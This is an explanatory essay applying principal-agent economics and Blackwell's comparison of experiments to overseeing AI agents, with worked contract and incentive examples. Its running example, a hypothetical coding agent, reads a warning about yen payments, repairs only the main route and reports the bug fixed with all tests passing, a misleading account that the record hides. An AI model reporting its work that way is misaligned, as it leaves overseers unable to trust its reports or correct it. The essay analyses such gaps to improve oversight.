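# Overseeing AI agents that know more than their overseers can observe

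## What the agent knows and what the overseer's record shows

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works on a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose what to do next. An overseer, which may be a person, a team or another model, judges the work to train the agent, approve its output or audit it afterwards. The agent nearly always had more information while working than the overseer has while judging. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent whose conduct the principal cannot fully observe. Statisticians had already worked out how to compare a good piece of evidence with a worse one, and results from both fields are relevant to AI agents.

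Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a payment program that sometimes charges customers twice. The agent opens forty files and reads in a comment that payments in Japanese yen, which are rare, take a separate route through the code, so every fix has to be made twice. The agent repairs only the main route. It runs the test suite, which contains no yen payment, and every test passes. Then it reports that it has fixed the double charge and that all tests pass. The overseer, an engineer, receives the code change, the test result and the report.

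| | The agent | The engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Code change | wrote it | sees it |
| Test result | saw it | sees it |
| Final report | wrote it | reads it |
| Warning about yen | read it | has not seen it |
| Yen route still faulty | had the facts to tell | has no reason to suspect it |
| No test covers yen | read the test files | could find out, but has no cue to look |
| How many customers pay in yen | has no information | knows |

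Saying that the agent "knows" something means only that the information was in the model's input when it chose its next step. The agent may have failed to act on the warning by mistake, or because nothing in its training rewarded the extra work, and the two look the same to the engineer.

### Where the information goes missing

A model acts through a harness, the software that runs it and carries out its tool calls. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hearsay* that the harness is usually the only writer of the log. The record is everything about a run that the overseer can consult: the log, the outputs, the test results and the agent's own report. The information gap is what the agent knew or did that the record, as the overseer actually uses it, does not show.

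Some events never enter the record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) states that "No field reveals an event that was never written." Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, exactly as released, and kept a separate log outside it. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, the records of 19 of 28 runs were missing replies rejected for this reason or one other. Those records contained nothing false, and each appeared complete. The payment job is a subtler case, because the agent ran no yen test and a logger cannot record a step that nobody takes.

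Other events are recorded, but nobody reads them. If the harness logged the contents of every file the agent opened, the log contains the yen warning word for word, perhaps six thousand lines down. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, expected this to become normal as tasks grew longer and more of the work happened out of the user's sight. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call it compression. The user gets a concise result, and the summary can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred. They warn that constant approval leads to fatigue and superficial consent, so asking the engineer to approve each step may not solve the problem.

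Other events appear in the record only in the agent's own words. If the report had added that the less common currencies also work, the engineer would have a claim about a check but no output from the check itself. Dai and colleagues call such text narration, and separate it from tool output that the harness recorded and from anything that a party outside the harness wrote. Shi and DiFranzo use the term substitution for cases where the system that acted also explains and validates its action. The claim about the currencies may be true, but if it is false, the rest of the record may not contradict it.

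These problems call for different fixes. More logging captures events that would otherwise go unrecorded, but it also adds to the records nobody reads. The auditability guidance in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. Such a log would contain the yen warning, and perhaps the point where the agent set it aside. But a reasoning trace is again the agent's own account of itself, and somebody still has to read it.

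### Missing information and missing skill

The engineer would understand the warning at once if she saw it, so none of this reflects on her competence. Overseers can also have everything the agent had in front of them and still be unable to judge it, as when a layman reads a long proof. A rough test for telling the two cases apart is whether the overseer would reach the right verdict if given everything the agent saw and unlimited time. If so, the overseer lacked information or the time to take it in; otherwise, the overseer lacked skill.

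This distinction also appears in research on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. In some, the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see, and debate did better than having a single AI argue for one answer. Where no text was hidden, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. The paper's own experiment also gave the debaters no private text. A strong model argued before weaker judges about scientific and technological topics that few laypeople know. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With weaker language models as judges, the results were mixed, and accuracy sometimes fell.

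The studies differ in their tasks and judges as well as in who could see what, and debate did help people who lacked expertise, so the contrast between them is not clean. Still, it is reason enough not to assume that a remedy for overseers who can't see a text will also help those who can't understand it. The payment job is deliberately a case of missing information alone, but real overseers will often lack both information and understanding.

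### Hidden action and hidden information

Economists divide the gap between what an agent knows and what its overseer can observe into two types of problem. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called them hidden action and hidden information.

In a hidden-action problem, the principal cannot directly observe what the agent does, and the outcome depends only partly on that action. If the action fully determined the outcome, the principal could infer the action from the outcome. Arrow's "notorious case" is the physician. The patient cannot check whether the physician is as diligent as she could be, and recovering does not prove that she was, since some patients recover under careless doctors. Economists also call this problem moral hazard, a term from insurance that Arrow thought applied only to special cases.

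In a hidden-information problem, the agent bases its action on something it has observed and the principal has not. The principal may see the action clearly but cannot tell whether it was the right one. Arrow's example is a factory in a planned economy. Its managers know better than the planners how much it could produce, and they have reason not to tell them, because modest targets are easier to meet.

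The payment job contains both hidden information and hidden action. The yen warning is hidden information because it is in a file the engineer has not opened, so she can read every line of the code change and still not know that the change is incomplete. The agent's failure to run a yen test is hidden action. The passing test suite does not reveal it, because the suite would have passed whether or not the agent ran a yen test. Each also helps conceal the other. If the engineer had known about the warning, for example, she would have asked for a yen test and noticed that it was missing.

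In the standard economic account, the gap between what the agent knows and what the overseer can observe does harm only when their interests also conflict. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* page, discussing why insurers leave customers to bear part of a loss, traces the problem to a conflict of interests combined with imperfect measurement. If people were equally careful whether insured or not, an insurer's inability to watch them would do no harm. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on this account too heavily, because avoidable harm can remain even when the human and the AI share a goal. In Tong's model, only the human knows what she values, and only the AI knows how good its proposed action is. In some cases the AI has the information that its action is harmful and shutting it down would help, but a short-sighted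 human trusts her prior expectation and does not step in. Tong attributes this harm to a lack of credible communication.

### When one signal is a degraded copy of another

To compare records exactly, let s be the true state, meaning everything about the run that matters to the judgement. Let o be the observation that reaches the overseer, and P(o | s) the probability of that observation when the state is s. In the payment job, s is either "sound" (yen payments work) or "faulty" (they do not), and o is a pass from the test suite. The main route has been repaired and no test touches yen, so P(pass | sound) = P(pass | faulty) = 1. By Bayes's rule, the engineer's probability that the program is sound is the same after the pass as before it, though the pass may still be excellent evidence about other faults.

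Each state here always produces the same observation, without noise, but an observation can still hide the state if several states produce it. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and discards the error messages. The user sees no error and cannot tell a failed installation from one that the assistant never attempted.

Most records are neither worthless nor perfect, so it is useful to rank them. Suppose an engineer thinks a program is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A careful code review gives the right verdict with probability 0.8 whether or not the program is sound, so it moves the engineer's probability that the program is sound to 0.8 or 0.2. A hurried review is right with probability 0.6 and moves it only to 0.6 or 0.4. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* uses these figures in a two-state example. If the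 careful verdict is flipped at random one time in three, it is right with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, the same as the hurried review. Statisticians therefore call the hurried review a garbling of the careful one. No processing of the hurried verdict alone can make it as accurate as the careful one.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved that a signal is at least as useful as any garbling of it, for any decision and any stakes. For two states, he also proved the converse, that if one signal is at least as useful as another for every decision, the second is a garbling of the first. After others had extended the equivalence to more states, Blackwell (1953) gave a new proof, in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, that no longer required a finite number of outcomes.

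Garbling can make a review worthless. Suppose that approving a sound program gains 1, approving a faulty one loses 3, and rejecting brings 0. Approving is then better than rejecting only when the probability of soundness exceeds 0.75. With the careful review, the engineer approves after a good verdict and gains an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 per approval. With the hurried review, her probability never rises above 0.6, so she rejects everything, as she would with no review, even though the hurried review is more accurate than a coin toss.

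Many pairs of signals, however, have no ranking. Holmstrom's (2003) lecture notes, *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, give a rule for cases with two states and two outcomes. One signal is better for everybody when the probabilities it leads to enclose those of the other. The careful review's 0.2 and 0.8 enclose the hurried review's 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose a yen test never fails a sound program and catches a faulty one half the time. A failure lowers the probability of soundness to 0, and a pass raises it to 2/3. Neither this pair nor the careful review's encloses the other. An engineer who needs 0.75 before she approves would not benefit from the test, because even a pass leaves the probability too low. One who would approve at anything above 0.1 would benefit from the test but not from the review, because she would approve after either verdict. So it may be impossible to say which of two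 records is more informative until somebody decides what the record is for.

In Blackwell's ordering, a summary written from the log alone is a garbling of the log, so it cannot add any information about s. It can still be useful, because the ordering ignores reading time, and an engineer may have only one hour for six thousand lines. The agent's own report need not be a garbling of the log, because the agent may have seen things that the log lacks. The report could therefore be more informative than the log, depending on what the agent includes.

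### In training and at the audit

The gap does its work at two moments: when a developer rewards behaviour in training, and when somebody audits a finished run.

The best-known way of rewarding behaviour by human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes the basic recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers begin with a language model that can follow instructions, show people pairs of outputs, and record which output they prefer. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives each output a score r. They fit it so that the probability of a person preferring output 1 to output 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means a chance of about 88 percent. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model toward outputs that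 the reward model scores highly.

In RLHF, people compare what they observe. If they are shown two repairs of the payment program, one that covers yen and one that does not, but not the warning, they may see no difference in quality or prefer the shorter change. The reward model learns from that preference. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Another part, as Lambert explains, is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks whose results a program can check. This removes the human comparison but not the gap between what the agent knows and what the overseer can observe, because a test result is also an observation. In the payment job, the test result is the same whether or not the yen route works.

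An auditor has to judge the agent's conduct after it is over. In a case Zhao constructed for teaching, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window and the mail gateway's log shows the delivery, but the server that issues the actual permissions has none on file. An auditor who had only the agent's log might well have stopped at the confirmation. A mistaken judgement in training can shape what the agent does in every later run, while a mistake at the audit affects the case at hand, such as whether the engineer releases the payment program. Before deciding, she can still ask for another record, if someone kept one.

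## What a partial signal is worth when pay depends on it

Blackwell's comparison of signals treats the state as fixed. The payment program is already sound or faulty when the engineer reads the review, and a better review only improves her chance of telling which. But if the worker knows in advance that his pay depends on the review, he may take more care, so the review can also affect whether the program is sound. According to Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, a further signal improves this kind of contract exactly when it carries information about the agent's action that the existing signals lack. Economists call this the informativeness principle. The theory concerns people who work for money and dislike risk, and it does not address whether training gives a model anything like a dislike of risk.

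### Paying for care that nobody can see

Suppose the company had hired a freelance programmer to repair the payment program. A careful repair takes him more effort than a careless one, but the company can observe only whether the program then runs for a month without charging anyone twice. The chance of that is 0.8 after a careful repair and 0.4 after a careless one.

A flat fee gives the programmer no financial reason to take care. A fee that depends on a clean month gives him one, but even if he is careful, he will lose money through bad luck one month in five. If he dislikes risk, he will want higher pay to make up for that. The company therefore has to balance the strength of the incentive against the extra pay.

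In some cases the company can avoid the trade-off. A programmer who did not mind risk could take on the whole gain or loss from his work, and Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that monitoring him would then bring no benefit. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmstrom adds the case where careful work never produces certain results. The company can attach a severe penalty to those results, and a careful programmer will never have to pay it.

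Outside such cases, let a be the agent's action, x the outcome that both sides observe, and w(x) the pay. Let f(x | a) be the probability (or probability density) of x when the agent chooses a. The agent's utility is u(w) − c(a), where c(a) is the cost of the action to him and u flattens as pay rises, which is what makes him risk-averse. The principal, who does not mind risk, wants the largest expected outcome after pay. She faces two constraints. The agent must do at least as well as he could elsewhere, and a must be the action he would choose for himself under the contract. The best contract then satisfies

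1/u′(w) = λ + μ · f_a/f

for each outcome x. Since u′(w) is the utility of one more dollar, the left side is what one more unit of the agent's utility costs the principal, and it rises with pay. The numbers λ and μ measure how costly the two constraints are to her, λ for keeping the agent and μ for motivating him. Holmstrom proved that μ is positive. The last term is the likelihood ratio, in which f_a is the rate at which the probability of x changes as effort increases. Pay is therefore higher after outcomes that more effort would have made more likely, and lower after outcomes that more effort would have made less likely.

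If the agent has only two actions, f_a/f becomes 1 − f_L/f_H, where f_H is the probability of the outcome under careful work and f_L is its probability under careless work. This is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a clean month and 1 − 0.6/0.2 = −2 for a double charge. Suppose the programmer's utility from pay is 2√w, a form that Holmstrom also uses, with w in thousands of dollars. Suppose also that working carefully lowers his utility by 1, and that his next-best job would give him a utility of 3. Then 1/u′(w) is √w, and the constraints give λ = 2 and μ = 0.5. For a clean month √w is 2.25, so he earns about $5,060. For a double charge √w is 1, so he earns $1,000. A careful programmer earns $4,250 on average. If the company could see whether he was careful, it could pay him a flat $4,000, so the hidden action costs it $250 per job.

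The deduction for a double charge is much larger than the bonus for a clean month because a double charge is stronger evidence. A double charge is three times as likely after careless work as after careful work, whereas a clean month is only twice as likely after careful work as after careless work. The best contract ties pay to evidence of effort, which can mean paying more for a smaller result. Suppose a salesman's results cluster around one figure in good years and a lower one in bad years. A result just below the good-year figure can be evidence of slacking, while a smaller result that is high for a bad year can be evidence of hard work.

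As Holmstrom points out in his lecture, the principal has nothing to infer, although all this looks like statistical inference. She designed the contract so that the agent would choose careful work, and in the model he does. The signal is valuable because he knows beforehand how his pay will respond to it. A log that the programmer did not expect anyone to use would not make him more careful, even if an auditor later found it useful.

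### When another signal improves the contract

Now let the company observe something else, y, such as a reviewer's verdict on the code. The formula for pay stays the same, with f(x, y | a) in place of f(x | a). If the likelihood ratio changes with y, the best pay depends on y as well. The company can ignore y if the probabilities factor as

f(x, y | a) = f(x | a) · g(y | x),

where g does not involve a. Once x is known, the chance of each value of y is then the same whatever the agent did. Statisticians call x a sufficient statistic in this case. Holmstrom proved that y improves the contract if and only if this factoring fails.

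One half of the proof shows that the principal gains nothing by making pay depend on y when y carries no new information about the action. If pay does vary with y, then for each x she can replace the varying pay with a fixed sum that gives the agent the same expected utility. His incentives stay the same, and because he dislikes risk, the fixed sum costs her less on average.

If instead y is informative, the principal can pay slightly more after values of y that effort makes more likely and slightly less after the others, keeping average pay the same. This gives the agent a little more reason to work but also exposes him to a little more risk. Halving the adjustment halves the added incentive but cuts the cost of the added risk by about three quarters, so a small enough adjustment is always worth making, even if y is very noisy. Holmstrom concluded that even the most casual supervision could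 benefit both parties.

In this basic model, the agent chooses his action with no more information than the principal has. An agent who comes across a warning about yen payments halfway through the job may know something the principal doesn't. Holmstrom also briefly treats this case, in which the agent privately observes something after accepting the contract but before acting. A signal that carries no new information is still worthless, and an informative one still has value except by an unlikely coincidence.

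### How much a signal is worth

A simpler model gives the size of the improvement, which the theorem does not. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out this model for any number of tasks. With one task, the agent chooses effort t, which is worth t to the principal and costs the agent t²/2. The principal observes x = t + ε, where ε is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ², and pays the agent αx + β. The slope α is the agent's share of each extra unit of measured output.

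The agent's risk aversion is r. In this model, risky pay is worth its average to him minus half of r times its variance. After the cost of effort, the contract is worth

αt + β − t²/2 − ½rα²σ².

He chooses t to make this as large as possible, which gives t = α. The principal receives t − αt − β. The sum of the two is the surplus, and β drops out because it only moves money from one to the other. Putting α in place of t gives

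α − α²/2 − ½rσ²α².

The surplus is largest when 1 − α − rσ²α = 0, so the best slope is α = 1/(1 + rσ²). At that slope, the surplus is 1/(2(1 + rσ²)).

When rσ² = 1, the slope is 0.5, so the agent supplies effort of 0.5. The benefit is 0.5, the cost of effort is 0.125 and the cost of risk is 0.125, which leaves a surplus of 0.25. If the principal could observe effort itself, she could get effort of 1 with no risk to the agent, and the surplus would be 0.5, so the noise halves the possible surplus.

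A second signal with independent noise of the same size lets her pay on the average of the two. The average has half the variance, so the slope rises to 0.67 and the surplus to 0.33. A third such signal would raise the surplus only to 0.375.

A noisier copy of the first signal adds nothing. Let y be x plus further noise of variance τ², and let pay be α₁x + α₂y + β. The agent's effort is α₁ + α₂, and the variance of his pay is (α₁ + α₂)²σ² + α₂²τ². The principal can remove the last term without changing effort by setting α₂ to zero and raising α₁ by the same amount.

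| What the principal observes | rσ² for the best measure | Slope and effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One signal and a noisier copy of it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Two independent signals of equal quality | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Effort itself | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

An informative signal can be worth very little. If the second independent signal had 99 times the variance of the first, the surplus would rise only from 0.25 to about 0.2513. This is an improvement under the principle, which assumes that signals are free. If reading the second signal cost more than about 0.0013, the principal would do better to ignore it.

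The straight-line pay rule can be defended, though it looks like an arbitrary assumption. The economist James Mirrlees found that, with normally distributed noise and no limit on the form of the contract, the principal could come as close as she liked to the surplus of full observation. She would pay a fixed wage and threaten a severe penalty for results so bad that a diligent agent would almost never produce them. This relies on the agent choosing his effort once, at the start, whereas real agents see how the work is going and adjust. For instance, a salesman who has already reached his monthly target may delay the next sale to get a head start on the following month. A constant commission gives him the same reward for each sale, however many he has made. In a 1987 paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a linear rule is the best one in a model where the agent adjusts his effort continuously.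 The one-task version leaves out the agent's choice of which parts of a job to work on.

The rows in the table are all easy to rank, but two measures are harder to compare when neither contains the other, as with a code review and a month of operation. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, points out that the informativeness principle does not apply to such pairs. Economists had already shown that a signal that is better in Blackwell's sense is also at least as good for incentives under standard assumptions. Xia gives the exact condition for one measure to cost the principal no more than another, for every agent and every action she might want. With payments between zero and a fixed maximum, each measure lets the principal create a certain set of patterns of expected reward across the possible states. The better measure is the one whose set contains the other's.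 This condition can rank some pairs that Blackwell's ordering leaves unranked. However, the two orderings normally agree when a signal has fewer possible values than there are states, as with two pass-or-fail tests of a program that could be in three or more states, so many pairs still have no ranking.

### Luck and damage

The principle also implies that a signal the agent cannot influence may still deserve a place in his contract, which can seem unfair at first. In the linear model with rσ² = 1, if half of the variance comes from market conditions that the principal can observe separately, she can subtract the market's effect from x and base his pay on the remainder. This halves the variance, raising the slope to 0.67 and the surplus to 0.33, the same improvement she would get from a second independent measure of effort.

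Holmstrom's example is a machine repairman whose pay depends on how long the machine runs. Some breakdowns come from parts he maintains and some from a part he can't control. If the principal can find out which part failed, the repairman should earn more for the same running time when the failure was not in his parts. Running time still counts in that case because his parts lasted at least that long. Similarly, an engineer who learns that the test server was faulty can discount a failed test, even though the programmer had no influence over the server.

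Accountants have a rule that people should answer only for what they can control, and paying somebody partly on market conditions or a colleague's results appears to break it. Holmstrom argues in his lecture that the rule properly means paying on the most informative measure available, which may require correcting for outside events. He also warns against correcting for everything. If oil executives' pay were fully corrected for the oil price, they would have less reason to consider it when they invest.

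Conversely, a signal can measure the outcome accurately but provide no evidence about conduct. Suppose that locking up properly makes a break-in less likely but has no effect on how much a burglar takes. A break-in is then evidence about the owner's care, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence. Under the best policy, the owner pays a fixed amount toward any loss and the insurer covers the rest.

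The freelance programmer's contract works the same way. Suppose that half of all double charges affect ten customers and half affect a thousand, however carefully he worked. Each kind then has a probability of 0.1 after careful work and 0.3 after careless work. The ratio is 3 for both, so his pay should be the same for both. The company needs an exact count of the affected customers to arrange refunds, but the count has no use in his contract. If careful work also tended to reduce the number of customers affected, the count would be evidence of how carefully he worked, and the contract should use it.

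### When an informative signal has no value

Holmstrom's proof checks only that the agent would not gain by working slightly more or slightly less, although the contract should leave him with no better action at all. Economists call this shortcut the first-order approach. It is valid if, for example, effort has diminishing returns throughout and better results are always stronger evidence of effort. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, argue that real temptations are often not small adjustments. An academic may consider staying at home for the day rather than leaving the office a minute early. Other choices, such as which project to pursue, have no natural order, so "slightly more" has no meaning.

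In the main example from Chaigneau and colleagues, a manager can run a project that suits the firm, shirk, or spend the firm's money on an unpromising project that interests him personally. His hours in the office are evidence about shirking. But if his real temptation is the unpromising project, he will put in the hours anyway, and paying for them does nothing. An audit of which project he chose would help. They therefore require a signal to be informative about every alternative to the action the principal wants, a condition they call global informativeness.

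Even a globally informative signal can be useless. In one of their examples, the agent has two equally attractive ways to shirk. After a good result, one value of the signal is evidence against the first way of shirking, and the other value is evidence against the second. Paying more for either value would make one way less tempting and the other more tempting by the same amount, so pay under the best contract does not depend on the signal. Such cases require an exact tie, and Chaigneau and colleagues prove that a globally informative signal is useful in all but a negligible set of cases, provided that the hidden action was costly to the principal to begin with.

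Limits on pay are a more serious problem for the principle, because they do not depend on a coincidence. Holmstrom noted that an informative signal might not help if the principal could use only certain kinds of contract. In *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (2017), Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb study a manager who does not mind risk and whose pay cannot fall below zero or rise above a maximum. The best contract pays him nothing if output is below a threshold and the maximum if it is above. An additional signal can only move the threshold, so it has value only if it is informative about effort at that level of output. Proof that a failed manager was negligent changes nothing, because his pay is already zero. If the manager dislikes risk, the limits usually apply to fewer outcomes, and more signals are useful.

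The three economists reach a similar result for borrowing in *When Is (Performance-Sensitive) Debt Optimal?* (2021). In their model, a manager keeps whatever is left after repaying investors. An extra signal changes the contract only if it is informative about his effort when output is high enough to cover the repayment. They mention the energy company Enron, whose investors noticed its misleading accounts only when it was already going bankrupt. By then, the contract could not punish the manager any further for what the investors had learned.

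An engineer who can only approve or reject a code change faces a similar limit. If she has already rejected a change because it failed a test, a log that shows careless work cannot make the verdict any worse. The same log could matter a great deal for a change that passed every test, because it might lead her to reject a change she would otherwise have approved.

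## How reward moves effort toward what is measured

In the one-task model, a stronger incentive can only make the agent work harder, but in most jobs he can also change what he works on. If the company pays the freelance programmer according to the tests his code passes, he can earn more by working longer, or by taking time away from yen payments, which no test covers. Holmstrom and Milgrom built their 1991 model to study how pay affects the way an agent divides his effort among tasks.

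### Two tasks and one cost

The agent chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks. Together these efforts cost him C and are worth B to the principal. She observes noisy signals of some or all of them, and pays him a fixed sum plus each signal multiplied by its own slope. As in the one-task case, the best contract maximizes the surplus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up teaching curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the narrow skills on the test. Let t₁ be effort on tested skills and t₂ effort on untested ones. Pay is αx + β as before, but the signal x = t₁ + ε now reflects only effort on tested skills.

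Let B₁ be the value of one more unit of tested effort and C₁ its cost to the teacher. B₂ and C₂ are the same quantities for untested effort. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which C₁ and C₂ rise as the teacher does more of the same task. C₁₂ is the rate at which the cost of one task rises as he does more of the other, and it is positive when time spent on one leaves less for the other.

The teacher adds tested effort until C₁ = α, and untested effort until C₂ = 0, since nobody pays him for it. The model therefore assumes that he does some untested work for its own sake. If he adds one unit of tested effort, C₂ rises by C₁₂, and he has to cut untested effort by C₁₂/C₂₂ to bring C₂ back to zero. The extra unit is therefore worth B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ to the principal, after subtracting the value of the effort it displaces. This is the numerator of the best slope:

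α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The denominator corrects for risk. If the tasks do not interact (C₁₂ = 0) and B₁ and C₁₁ are both 1, the formula reduces to the one-task slope, 1/(1 + rσ²).

Suppose the test is perfectly accurate, so σ² is zero, and a unit of tested effort is worth 1. If tested effort has no effect on untested effort, the best slope is 1. If each unit of tested effort displaces half a unit of untested effort, and untested effort is also worth 1 per unit, the best slope is 0.5. If untested effort is instead worth 3 per unit, the best slope is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. The principal would then want to charge the teacher for good test results, even though she values the tested skills and can measure them without error. In practice, a negative slope would fail if the teacher could lower the scores without effort, for instance by telling pupils to leave answers blank.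 In that case, the principal would do best to ignore the scores.

C₁₂ can also be negative. For example, a programmer who studies the main route closely may find the yen route easier to repair afterwards. If each unit of tested effort brings half a unit of untested effort with it, the best slope in the same example is 1.5, which is more than the tested work is worth by itself. So before weakening the reward because some work is unmeasured, the principal has to know whether the measured work competes with that work or supports it.

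### When a fixed wage is the best contract

The strongest result in the paper concerns tasks that compete completely, meaning that the agent's cost depends only on his total effort T = t₁ + t₂. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time (t₁) but not his courtesy or attention to detail (t₂). They assume that the unmeasured part is essential, so the owner's benefit B is zero whenever t₂ is zero. They also assume that the contractor will do some work without extra pay, because his cost falls until total effort reaches T₀ and rises after that. They prove (Proposition 1) that the best linear contract then pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

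We can prove this by comparing the possible slopes. With a slope of zero, the contractor works T₀ and has no preference about how to divide it, so the owner can ask for the division she likes best. She gets a positive B, his cost is at its minimum, and he bears no risk.

With any positive slope, the contractor earns more at the same cost by moving effort from detail to speed. He therefore puts all his effort into speed, and B is zero. His cost is at least as high as under the fixed wage, so the contract is worse.

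With a negative slope, he avoids the measured task and puts all of T₀ into the unmeasured one. The owner could ask for that division under a fixed wage without exposing him to risk. A negative slope therefore never does better than the fixed wage.

Suppose the contractor puts t₁ and t₂ units of effort into the two tasks, for a total of T. His cost is (T − 2)²/2 and the value of his work is 2√(t₁t₂). Under a fixed wage he supplies 2 units, the owner asks for 1 of each, and the surplus is 2. A bonus of 0.5 per unit of measured work raises his effort to 2.5 units but moves all of it to the measured task, so the value falls to zero and the surplus to −0.125. Even a bonus of 0.01 would reduce the value to zero, because he would still neglect the unmeasured task.

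This sudden collapse comes from the assumption that the contractor can switch between the two kinds of effort without any loss to himself. If he loses something by switching, the earlier formula applies, and a small bonus does only a little damage. The result also assumes that he works without extra pay and divides his effort as the owner asks when he has no reason to prefer another split. If he worked only for extra pay, a fixed wage would produce no work, and a bonus would produce only work that is worthless by itself.

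The owner does better if she can measure the previously unmeasured part of the work, even badly. Holmström explains in his lecture that, when the tasks compete completely, she has to set the same pay slope for both, because the agent drops whichever task pays less. In the example, if speed is measured without noise and detail with noise of rσ² = 1, the best common slope is 1/(1 + rσ²) = 0.5, and the surplus is 2.25. If she could measure both perfectly, the slope would be 1 and the surplus 2.5. The noise in measuring detail halves the reward for speed, and as that noise grows, both slopes approach zero.

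Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward timely completion, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial construction is more standardized, so buyers can specify and check its quality, which makes it safer to reward speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another explanation: homeowners often change the design halfway through, which voids any clause about timing.

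### When the agent can see what the principal cannot

Pay can also misdirect an agent who has only one task. The economist George Baker analysed such a case in a 1992 paper, *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*. In his model, the agent accepts a contract, learns something about the circumstances, and then decides how hard to work. The principal never learns the circumstances.

Let effort a cost the agent a²/2. It is worth V·a to the principal and adds P·a to the performance measure. V and P depend on the circumstances, and the contract can use only the total P·a. The agent earns a fixed sum plus b for each unit of measured performance, so he chooses a = bP. The average surplus is

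E[V·bP − (bP)²/2] = b·E[VP] − b²·E[P²]/2,

where E denotes the average over circumstances. It is largest when

b = E[VP]/E[P²].

The reward should therefore be strong if effort raises the measure in the same circumstances where it creates value, and weak if effort can raise the measure a great deal in circumstances where it creates little value.

Suppose the fault is equally likely to be in code that the tests cover or in code that no test covers, and the programmer learns which on starting work. A unit of care is worth 1 to the company in either case. It adds 2 to the test results in the first case and nothing in the second, so V = (1, 1) and P = (2, 0). Then E[VP] = 1 and E[P²] = 2, and the best slope is 0.5.

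| | Tests cover the fault | No test covers it | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a unit of effort, V | 1 | 1 | |
| Effect on the measure, P | 2 | 0 | |
| Effort at slope 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Effort at slope 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal effort | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

At a slope of 0.5, the programmer works as hard as he should when tests cover the fault, and does nothing when they do not. The company gets half the possible surplus. At a slope of 1, he works twice as hard as he should on tested code. That effort is worth 2 and costs 2, so the company would do as well with no repair.

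A slope of 1 would look reasonable to the company because, averaged over the two situations, a unit of effort adds 1 to the measure and is worth 1. If the company checked the tests by assigning the same amount of effort to many repairs, it would find the tests unbiased. The tests become misleading when the programmer chooses his own effort, because he works where effort raises the measure.

This example does not depend on risk aversion. If luck also affected the test results, a programmer who did not mind risk would behave the same way, and the best slope would still be 0.5. The company also could not solve the problem by letting him bear the whole gain or loss from his work, because the contract can use only the test results.

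At the best slope, the contract achieves a fraction E[VP]²/(E[V²]·E[P²]) of the possible surplus, which is 1/2 in the example. Doubling every test score leaves the fraction unchanged, since the company would halve the slope. Repeating the same tests does not help either. The company needs a new measure that responds to effort in the situation where the old one does not, such as one with P = (0, 2). This second measure is just as distorted by itself, but if the company paid 0.5 per unit of each measure, the programmer would supply one unit of effort in each situation and the company would get the full surplus of 0.5.

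### Private knowledge as a set of tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher has two tasks and no private knowledge, but they point out in a footnote that their model also covers Baker's programmer, who has one task and private knowledge. An agent who can respond differently to different circumstances chooses an effort for each circumstance, which is mathematically the same as choosing an effort for each of several tasks. A principal who can't tell which circumstance occurred is therefore in the same position as one who can't tell which task the effort went into.

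The programmer example can be treated as a job with two tasks, of which the company measures only the first. Let t₁ be the programmer's effort if tests cover the fault and t₂ his effort if they do not. Each situation has probability 1/2, so the average value is t₁/2 + t₂/2, the average cost is t₁²/4 + t₂²/4, and the average measure is (1/2) × 2t₁ = t₁. The programmer never faces both situations at once, so the two efforts do not compete and C₁₂ is zero. With no noise, the formula for the teacher gives α = B₁ = 0.5, the same slope as Baker's.

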